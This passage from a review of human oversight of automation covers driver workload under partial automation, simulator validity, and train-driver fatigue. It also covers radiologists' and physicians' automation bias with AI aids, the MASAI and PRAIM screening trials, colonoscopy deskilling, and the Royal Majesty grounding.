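In two studies, physiological measurements did not show that supervising a partially automated car is easier than driving manually. Lohani and colleagues (2021) recorded the heart activity of 71 people driving real cars on the road for about 80 minutes, with and without partial automation. McDonnell and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain in groups of the same size and similar age. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, reports that heart rate, heart rate variability,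 two brain rhythms linked to workload and response times to a repeated signal were all about the same in both modes.

These null results carry some weight. When 71 people each drive both ways, an experiment has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 / √71 ≈ 0.33

standard deviations, where 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier for sample sizes. A large fall in workload would almost certainly have appeared, but a small one could have escaped.

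Other road studies did find differences, in both directions. Figalová and colleagues (2024) played occasional odd sounds to 30 drivers and found larger brain responses during manual driving, which suggests that the drivers had more attention to spare then. Stapel and colleagues (2019) found that drivers rated the work as easier with automation, but only if they were already used to it. The same 16 drivers responded more slowly to a repeated signal when the automation was on. Slower responses usually mean a higher workload, so on this evidence automation increased workload even though experienced users felt it made driving easier.

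Vasta and Biondi point out that a bored, disengaged driver may also respond slowly. That would resolve the contradiction, but it would also mean that the response task cannot distinguish an overloaded driver from a disengaged one. An experimenter also rode in the car in all but one of the workload studies, and drivers are less likely to doze or check their messages when someone is observing them.

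### Weeks and months of ordinary use

Naturalistic studies use cameras and sensors to record people on their everyday drives, without an experimenter present. Researchers later code where the drivers looked and what they did with their hands. Vasta and Biondi summarize three such projects, all published in 2021. Reagan and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed 10 drivers for four weeks. At Virginia Tech, Noble and colleagues followed 19 drivers for up to a year, and Dunn and colleagues analysed two groups with at least a year of data.

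| Project | Drivers | What changed with partial automation on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reagan and colleagues | 10 | No overall change in other activities, but more handling of phones in the second part of the trial |
| Noble and colleagues | 19 | More glances away from the road, a longer longest glance and more phone browsing, but no overall change in other activities |
| Dunn and colleagues, first group | 30 | More time looking away and more activities that occupied the eyes or hands |
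| Dunn and colleagues, second group | 120 | No change in time looking away or in such activities |

The increase in phone use over the four weeks is what one would expect if drivers slowly stop checking a machine that keeps working, and no simulator session can reveal such a change. Each driver served as his or her own comparison, so the increase can't come from careless people choosing automation, but there were only 10 drivers. Several road experiments also found that people with more experience of partial automation felt more relief or spent more time on other tasks, though they may have gained that experience because they liked using the system.

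The largest group in the table changed least, and a simple comparison of automation on with automation off can mislead anyway, because drivers choose when to use it. If they switch it off in heavy traffic, as Halin and colleagues' participants tended to do, the comparison is between easy roads under automation and difficult roads under manual control. A longer glance at a phone may then be due to the empty highway rather than the automation. MIT's Gershon and colleagues, whose work Halin and colleagues cite, found that drivers in real traffic changed the level of automation often, not necessarily to avoid an immediate risk but often because the system did not do what they expected or preferred.

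Telling drivers which mode to use removes this problem, but the instruction itself can alter their behaviour. Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied 30 people over six to eight weeks and had them drive with automation, by hand, or however they liked. The drivers spent more time on other activities under either instruction than when they could choose. Vasta and Biondi report that study's workload results inconsistently, with no difference between the two instructed modes in their table but lower workload with automation in their text.

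### Two reviews with different answers

In 2014, De Winter and colleagues converted workload ratings from 32 studies to a scale from 0 to 100 and found that average workload was lower when more of the driving was automated. The average was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 when both steering and speed were automated. In 12 studies with a visual task on an in-car screen, drivers completed 12 percent more tasks with adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and 161 percent more when the car also steered.

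Eleven years later, Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no overall difference in workload between manual driving and partial automation. The effects below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means that whatever was measured was greater under automation.

| Measure | Effect of partial automation | 95% interval |
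| --- | --- | --- |
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, drivers' ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, heart, brain and other body measures | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, mainly response times | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, on the road | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

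The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. De Winter and colleagues included any system that controlled both steering and speed, even if it let the driver stop watching the road, and measured workload mainly through ratings. Vasta and Biondi included only systems that the driver must supervise. Drivers have less to do when they can stop watching the road, but supervising a system replaces the work of steering with the work of monitoring. Almost all the studies in the older review also used simulators, but this probably matters less, because workload effects in the newer review did not differ significantly between simulators and roads.

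Automation lowered workload ratings by 0.58 standard deviations in the five studies where drivers had another task both with and without automation. Ratings hardly changed in the 12 studies where drivers had no other task. Automation seems to relieve drivers mainly when they have something else to do, which is also when they are most likely to stop supervising it.

The most robust result in the newer review is that drivers look away from the road more. Glances at the instrument panel, which drivers may need to check, do not fully explain this result, and a test for missing studies found no sign of bias. The same test suggested bias in the results on workload and on drivers' other activities, where small studies tended to report larger effects.

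There are several plausible reasons why simulator and road studies differ in how much drivers do other activities. Only three simulator samples contributed to the estimate. Texting in a simulator poses no physical danger, and the experimenters often provide the distracting task and expect people to do it. On the road, drivers face the police, their passengers and other traffic. Some road studies also recruited people who had never used the automation and may have been too wary to try much. Simulators therefore probably exaggerate what drivers do in their first hours with a system, but they may understate what the same drivers do after a year.

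Field trials have also produced conflicting results. De Winter and colleagues cite a European trial in which drivers using adaptive cruise control were about three times as likely as manual drivers to do other tasks. In an American trial, 66 drivers spent 19 percent of their time on other tasks with or without the system.

### Takeover time and the validity of simulators

A simulator has absolute validity if it produces the same numbers as real driving, and relative validity if it produces the same differences between conditions, in the same direction. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds to respond to one warning sound and 4 to another in a simulator, but 2 and 3 seconds in a real car. The simulator has relative validity because it correctly shows which sound gets the faster response and by how much, but its times are a second too long.

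Relative validity is enough for a designer choosing between the two sounds, but a regulator deciding how many seconds of warning a car must give needs absolute validity. The distinction matters most for takeover time, the interval between a request to take over and the moment the driver resumes control. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and that their times varied more. In earlier experiments they reviewed, drivers needed a median of 2.5 seconds and in some cases up to 15. At 75 miles an hour, a car covers about 84 metres in 2.5 seconds and 500 metres in 15.

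Drivers can resume control and still drive poorly. Schwarz, in a paper published by the US road safety regulator, cites evidence that drivers of highly automated cars may take about 15 seconds to resume control, and that the car can take 40 seconds to become fully stable again. In the simulator experiment with warnings of five and seven seconds, drivers avoided the obstacle with either warning, but with the shorter one they checked their mirrors less and more often braked instead of steering around it. An evaluator who recorded only collisions would have rated the two warnings as equally good.

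*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared handovers in a simulator with handovers on the road, where people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot. Different people took part in each setting. Handover times in the two settings were strongly correlated, both for switching the automation on and for taking back control, and the researchers took this as support for using the simulator.

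The correlation between simulator and road times is weaker evidence than it sounds. It could be perfect even if every time on the road were a second shorter, so it can support only relative validity. Because different people drove in the simulator and on the road, the researchers could not compare each person's two times. They had to compare the two distributions, presumably by pairing the fastest time in one with the fastest in the other and so on up to the slowest. Any two lists of times sorted this way will usually correlate strongly. The road handovers were also calm, since nobody may stage an emergency on a public road, so the comparison provides little evidence about the urgent takeovers that matter most.

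Workload ratings from driving simulators have poor absolute validity. According to de Winter and colleagues, ratings are typically higher in real cars than in matched simulator experiments, but one study found an average of 14 out of 100 on a real country road and 25 in a simulator. People are used to their own cars but not to simulators, so the simulator scores would probably fall after some days of practice.

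Simulators that don't move also leave out physical effects. On a test track, when a car braked by itself, drivers accidentally pressed the accelerator in 88 percent of cases because the deceleration threw them forward. In one scenario of the experiment with the bend, the car braked hard for no reason. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, although the experimenters had described the system to half of the participants as the car's manual would. In a real car, the deceleration might have made some of those 25 drivers press the accelerator accidentally.

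Repeating a surprise event distorts results in any setting. In one experiment reviewed by de Winter and colleagues, 16 of 44 drivers responded the first time a critical event required braking, and 36 of 44 responded the second time. This is much stronger evidence of a first-failure effect than the laboratory experiments with gauges provided, though the drivers may just have learned the scenario. Averaging the two trials would hide the difference between surprised and experienced drivers.

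### Train drivers on a closed line

On railways, partial automation corresponds to Grade of Automation 2, in which the train accelerates and brakes by itself while the driver works the doors, supervises and intervenes if something goes wrong. Earlier research linked this grade to lower workload but more fatigue than the next grade up. Older safety devices make the driver press a pedal or button regularly to confirm that they are awake, but drivers learn to do this automatically, even when they are no longer alert.

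Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, looked for bodily signs of fatigue. They tested 14 professional drivers in a cab simulator and six others on a real line in Saxony that was closed to other trains. Everyone drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a memory task with spoken numbers, and then drove for another 15 minutes. While driving, participants sounded the horn when they saw orange targets beside the track. The table gives averages for the first and second drives.

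| | Simulator | Real train |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sleepiness rating (1 to 9) | 3.2, then 5.5 | 2.2, then 3.3 |
| Heart rate variability (standardized) | −0.35, then 0.32 | −0.31, then 0.32 |
| Breathing rate (standardized) | 0.09, then −0.08 | 0.13, then −0.11 |
| Slow brain rhythm (frontal theta) | 5.9, then 5.8 | 6.8, then 5.4 |
| Seconds to respond to a target | 4.5, then 3.7 | 11.7, then 3.5 |

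Bosch and colleagues recommend heart rate variability and breathing for future monitoring, because these measures changed in the expected direction in both settings. Brain rhythms and blink duration did not. Responses to the targets became faster, not slower, although only three drivers on the real train provided usable response times.

None of the tests of statistical significance succeeded, and on the real train most of them never could have. The researchers compared each driver's two drives with a test based on the direction and rank of the changes. If all n drivers change in the same direction, the probability of so extreme a result by chance is

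p = 2 / 2ⁿ

which is 0.06 for the five drivers with usable heart data. Even a perfect result would have missed the usual limit of 0.05. With six drivers, p is 0.03, but the researchers also corrected for making several tests, and correcting for only two would raise it to 0.06.

The similar heart figures in the two settings are weaker evidence than they appear. Bosch and colleagues expressed each driver's readings relative to that driver's own average, which removes any difference in level between the simulator and the train. The figures can therefore support relative validity but not absolute validity. Everyone also did the two drives in the same order, and de Winter and colleagues noted that heart rates fall as people get used to an experiment, so the heart data may reflect drivers settling in.

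The study has further weaknesses as a comparison of simulator and reality. The simulator controlled the train's speed, while drivers on the real line controlled it themselves. The real-train drivers were also older, with an average age of 52, compared with 38 for the simulator drivers. The researchers wanted to detect the fatigue that comes from having nothing to do, but an hour of hard mental arithmetic or memory work is a poor substitute for it.

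Measurement was difficult on the real train. Vibration interrupted the sensors' connections, the wireless link became overloaded when several devices ran at once, and eye tracking produced usable blink data for only three of the six drivers. A monitoring system that works in a simulator may therefore give no usable data for half the drivers in a real cab.

### Darkness, glare and fog

Lee and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of the effect of darkness. When the pedestrian approaching from the left stopped at the kerb, drivers first looked at the pedestrian after about 1.5 seconds by day and 2.2 seconds after dark. When the pedestrian crossed, the times were 1.9 and 2.3 seconds, a difference that just missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Darkness made no clear difference to how soon drivers looked at the pedestrian from the right, who walked faster, or at the oncoming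 car, which was signalling. It also did not change how quickly drivers responded to the events that became real hazards.

The researchers had thought that automation might free attention and so help drivers more at night, but they found no such interaction. Automation delayed responses by day and by night, and darkness delayed some first glances with and without automation. All the sessions took place between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. to keep sleepiness out of the results. The experiment therefore tested only darkness, not the fatigue and monotony that a tired driver would also face when supervising a car at midnight.

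The evidence on glare concerns the measuring equipment more than the driver. Bosch and colleagues note that low sun, dashboard reflections and sudden changes of light at tunnel entrances can disrupt cameras that track a train driver's eyes. A system that uses such a camera to check whether the driver is watching may therefore fail when the driver also has trouble seeing.

For fog, Halin and colleagues cite research on conditional automation in which low visibility had no significant effect on how well drivers took over, whereas dense traffic affected both the speed and the quality of the takeover. This is only partly reassuring, because simulated fog hides the road from the driver but leaves the automation working unless it is programmed to fail. On a real road, fog may also obscure the cameras' view, so the car would request a takeover when the driver can see least.

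## Reader studies and clinical trials of AI aids in medicine

A radiologist using an AI aid has more time to decide than a driver, but a small tumour is much harder to see than a parked car. Medicine also has evidence that driving and aviation lack, because researchers can randomly assign tens of thousands of patients to an examination with or without the aid and then count the diseases that clinicians missed.

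Most studies of AI aids are reader studies, which are much smaller than clinical trials. Clinicians judge the same set of cases with and without an aid, and researchers compare their answers with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy or later follow-up. To learn what happens when the aid fails, researchers choose cases it gets wrong or make up wrong outputs. They also include a higher proportion of cases with disease than clinicians would normally see. Breast screening finds about six cancers in every 1,000 women, so collecting 30 cancers would take about 5,000 ordinary mammograms (breast X-rays). Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used one cancer case for every healthy case.

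### Cancers that the aid left unmarked

In an early British trial, fifty readers judged 180 mammography cases with and without ImageChecker, a program that marked areas that might be cancer. The marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. But the program had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how people behave when it fails. So for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. It had marked the wrong place in 11 of those 20 and nothing in the other 9.

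Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the new cases with the program's marks. They caught only 52 percent of the cancers, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the aid | Correct decisions without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
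| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Even with those excluded, readers detected far fewer of the unmarked cancers with the aid (33 percent) than without it (54 percent).

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The aided readers recalled fewer healthy women and did slightly worse on cancers that the program had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall patients in general. Their higher rate of clearing healthy unmarked cases suggests that this reluctance alone would have lowered detection of the unmarked cancers from 46 to about 32 percent, but detection fell to 21 percent.

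But the missing marks may have caused the caution. In the earlier trial, where the same people read each case with and without the aid, the aid made them more likely to clear healthy women they had been unsure about. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching an unmarked image too early, while others saw something doubtful but were reassured by the lack of a mark.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the marks to 39 percent with them. Because the same readers worked under both conditions, a difference between groups cannot explain the fall.

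The readers in the 2004 study had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring, because only one or two of about ten unmarked cases in each 60-case set of the earlier trial were cancers. In the new set, 9 of 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, eight thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier, and five found the program more useful than before because it produced fewer distracting marks. The readers had apparently not noticed that the program was missing far more cancers.

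### Wrong ratings and the reader's experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how wrong advice affects radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

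| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm because they compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. Some of the 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists may reflect losing the help that correct advice gave them. The radiologists were still poor at judging when to follow the advice. Accepting every suggestion from the fake AI would have given the right answer on 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70 percent. Inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62 percent and very experienced ones about 71 percent.

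An unaided baseline also matters for scoring automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans with and without AI. In the scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without the AI and 23 percent with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it was 63 percent both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so it is uncertain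 whether the very experienced readers were really unaffected.

Both studies suggest that experience protects people, whereas Wiener thought it contributes to complacency. The two views are compatible because these radiologists had experience reading images, while Wiener was concerned with experience using a machine that rarely fails. A radiologist could gain a lot of both kinds of experience over the same ten years.

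### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors can now also get a written diagnosis from a large language model. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions, although all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The course didn't prevent the harm, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether it reduced it. As with the radiologists who used the fake AI, the physicians who got bad advice were compared with people who got better advice.

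*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. They were about ten times as likely to decide correctly with correct AI advice as with no advice, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy to well below the unaided level. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 percent or less.

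In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their diagnoses about equally. This is evidence against the idea that people follow a machine because they think it is better than a human, at least for doctors faced with a hard case and a confident second opinion.

Researchers can also measure the overall effect of AI advice without altering it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, and the adjusted difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians' main problem was that they gained almost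 nothing from advice that was usually good.

Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking again, while checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This would explain why doctors both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice from the same kind of system, but the trial did not test it.

### Breast screening with real patients

The largest randomized trial of an AI aid in this field is Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the alternative:

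1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they also see marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them.
4. They recall the women with the highest 1 percent of scores unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

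| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. There were 12 percent fewer interval cancers, with a plausible range from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so the trial narrowly met its target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

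Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but reduced interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, by only 11. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI found them earlier. Others might never have harmed the woman, and treating those does more harm than good. Screening with AI found 68 early cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 45 without AI, and many cancers of this kind never become dangerous. The trial did not measure deaths.

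Lång and colleagues designed the procedure to make use of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew that a score was low and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was high. Because the false alarm rate did not rise, they saw no sign of harmful automation bias. But a rise in false alarms would reveal only radiologists who recall too many women because of the AI. In the 2004 study, readers missed cancers because the aid had not marked them, and that kind of harm would show up among interval cancers.

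Even in the number of interval cancers, the effect of overreliance could be hard to see. Earlier studies found that only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, which would be about 19 to 28 of the 93 in the standard group. If overreliance made radiologists miss five more, the total would rise by about 5 percent, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

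### Cancers found and missed in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study covered more women but did not assign them at random. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI software. Before anyone read the examinations, the AI tagged those that looked clearly normal. A "safety net" alert appeared only if a radiologist had judged an examination normal that the AI rated highly suspicious.

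After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and radiologists recalled about the same share of women in both groups. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which moved difficult cases into the comparison group.

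Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting the safety net's alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some.

The study is also a rough test, under real conditions, of what readers do when the aid wrongly reassures them. The AI classified the comparison group's examinations too, but the ordinary software did not show the results.

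| Examinations that the AI classed as normal | Number | Cancers that radiologists found anyway | Rate per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read with the AI software | 154,891 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Read without it | 107,164 | 25 | 2.3 |

At the rate in the bottom row, radiologists using AI would have found about 36 cancers among these women instead of 20. The tag may have led them to miss about 16 cancers, an effect that reader studies would lead us to expect. That loss is small compared with the 204 cancers found after alerts. The estimate is uncertain, because a gap this wide would arise by chance roughly one time in 15 and the radiologists chose which software to use. But it shows how an aid can make people worse at finding the cancers it misses and still increase the total number they find.

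### Fewer readings and mental workload

In MASAI, workload meant the number of readings, including those at meetings where radiologists discuss doubtful cases. This is a sensible measure for a hospital short of radiologists, but it is a weak indicator of mental workload. The listed outcomes of MASAI and PRAIM include no measure of mental workload.

Even the time saved is uncertain, because Lång and colleagues did not measure it. They estimated that AI would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of reading across the first 80,000 women, assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will read an examination may take longer over it. The researchers had worried that anxiety about reading alone would send more cases to discussion meetings, but the number hardly changed (1,584 with AI and 1,576 without).

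PRAIM recorded reading times only for the AI software. The median was 16 seconds for an examination tagged as normal, 30 seconds for an untagged one and 99 seconds for one with a safety-net alert. Normal images are easier, so they should take less time. Radiologists may also have looked less carefully because of the tag, but separating the two effects would require reading times from the comparison group. The 56.7 percent cut in workload that Eisemann and colleagues report comes from a hypothetical calculation in which no radiologist reads the examinations tagged as normal.

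Using AI to sort the examinations also changes how often a radiologist finds a cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found a cancer in one in 14 of the examinations that two of them read, about one in 1,000 of those that only one read, and about one in 5,000 of those scored 1 to 7. At 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist would find about one cancer every 20 hours in the examinations read by one radiologist and every 100 hours in those scored 1 to 7, compared with roughly every four hours without AI. A radiologist may therefore have fewer images to read but become less willing to report a rare signal, as the observers in the vigilance experiments did.

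### Why the two designs can disagree

A reader study with planted errors measures how much harm an AI aid does when it is wrong. A clinical trial measures the aid's net effect, which also depends on how often it is right, so the two can give different results for the same radiologists and both be correct.

In this invented example, radiologists working alone find 80 percent of the cancers that an AI would mark and 50 percent of those it would miss, which tend to be harder to see. With the AI, they find 90 percent of the marked cancers but only 25 percent of the unmarked ones. The table shows how many of 100 cancers radiologists find with and without the AI when it misses 20, as it might in a clinic, and when it misses 60, as it might in a reader study.

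| | AI misses 20 of 100 | AI misses 60 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked cancers found without AI | 64 of 80 | 32 of 40 |
| Marked cancers found with AI | 72 of 80 | 36 of 40 |
| Unmarked cancers found without AI | 10 of 20 | 30 of 60 |
| Unmarked cancers found with AI | 5 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| **All cancers found without AI** | **74** | **62** |
| **All cancers found with AI** | **77** | **51** |

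The radiologists behave identically in both columns, yet the AI helps in one and does serious harm in the other. If e is the share of cancers that the AI misses, the gain and the loss cancel out when

10 × (1 − e) = 25 × e, so e = 10/35 ≈ 29%

In the old British trial, ImageChecker missed about 30 percent of the cancers and had no average effect. The match with the example is only suggestive because the example's rates are made up, but it shows that a null result can occur when a benefit and a harm are of similar size.

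A good net result can also hide harm. In the left-hand column, the AI helps radiologists find eight more marked cancers but makes them miss five unmarked ones. A trial would show a net gain of three, so a designer who saw only that result would not know that the AI had harmed five women or that there was something to fix.

Current systems probably miss few enough cancers to be on the favourable side, though the miss rate depends on which cancers are counted. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an older version of one system gave its top score to 87 percent of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version to 93.5 percent. Both versions gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. The figures for screen-detected cancers overstate the AI's sensitivity because they leave out cancers that radiologists missed.

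The error rate in use can also differ greatly from what buyers expect. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice these error rates.

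Error rates do not explain every difference between the designs. For most women, MASAI compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists, so its result depends on what the second radiologist contributes as well as on how people use AI. Reader studies have no patients at risk, and Alberdi and colleagues cite research in which mammographers' accuracy in a test was only weakly related to their accuracy at work. Like the break-even calculation for the icing aid, the example leaves out that people may check a more reliable aid less. Lång and colleagues warned of this for AI screening, and Eisemann and colleagues noted that their data came from the radiologists' first period with the software. Favourable early results may not last.

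### Detection after the aid is gone

Neither design shows how clinicians perform when they later work without the aid, the medical version of return-to-manual performance. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark these on the screen. Sánchez reviews two randomized trials in which AI raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma found, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other.

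Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, at four Polish centres that had introduced it for routine use. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of detection were still about 31 percent lower than before AI was introduced.

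The obvious interpretation is that the doctors had come to depend on the marks. But nobody assigned the AI at random, and the same fall could have other causes:

- The patients may have changed. Once some colonoscopies used AI, those done without it may have involved people less likely to have adenomas.
- Detection may have been falling already, or may vary with the season.
- The doctors may have been busier or had less time for each patient, which would affect detection without any loss of skill.

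The adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers recorded. With so few doctors, a change in the habits of three or four could also produce much of the result.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

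| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' detection rate was higher after AI than before, but the difference disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three who had found polyps least often before AI did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's rate.

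For the experienced doctors, who are more comparable to the Polish group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway. A smaller fall in the detection rate, from 28 to about 23 percent, is still possible.

Both studies may be right. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and in one of the randomized trials AI helped most with small adenomas. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Stronger evidence would come from giving AI to randomly chosen doctors for a year or more and periodically testing both groups without it.

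## Accident investigations, incident reports and surveys

An accident investigator starts with a failure that nobody caught in time and works backwards. The people involved had often used the system for months and did not know that anyone would study them, conditions that no experimenter can arrange. But the investigator can't rerun the event without the automation to see whether the same person would have done better.

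### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a ship whose autopilot steered a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable separated from its connector. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position and the ship's heading and speed. It marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, so the autopilot kept steering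 by the estimates and no longer corrected for wind and current.

The officers had at least seven ways to discover the error.

| Possible warning | Why it did not help |
| --- | --- |
| The GPS receiver's alarm | It chirped for one second in the chart room, behind the bridge console, and the installer had not connected a louder one |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's screen | They were small, and officers had often seen them during brief losses of signal |
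| The autopilot's position alarm | It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, which used the same heading and speed, so the two always agreed |
| Hourly positions plotted on the chart | The officers copied them from the GPS receiver |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation receiver | It was working, but nobody compared it properly with the GPS |
| The depth alarm | Someone had left it at 0 metres, the setting for harbours, instead of 3 |
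| Lookouts | They reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did nothing |

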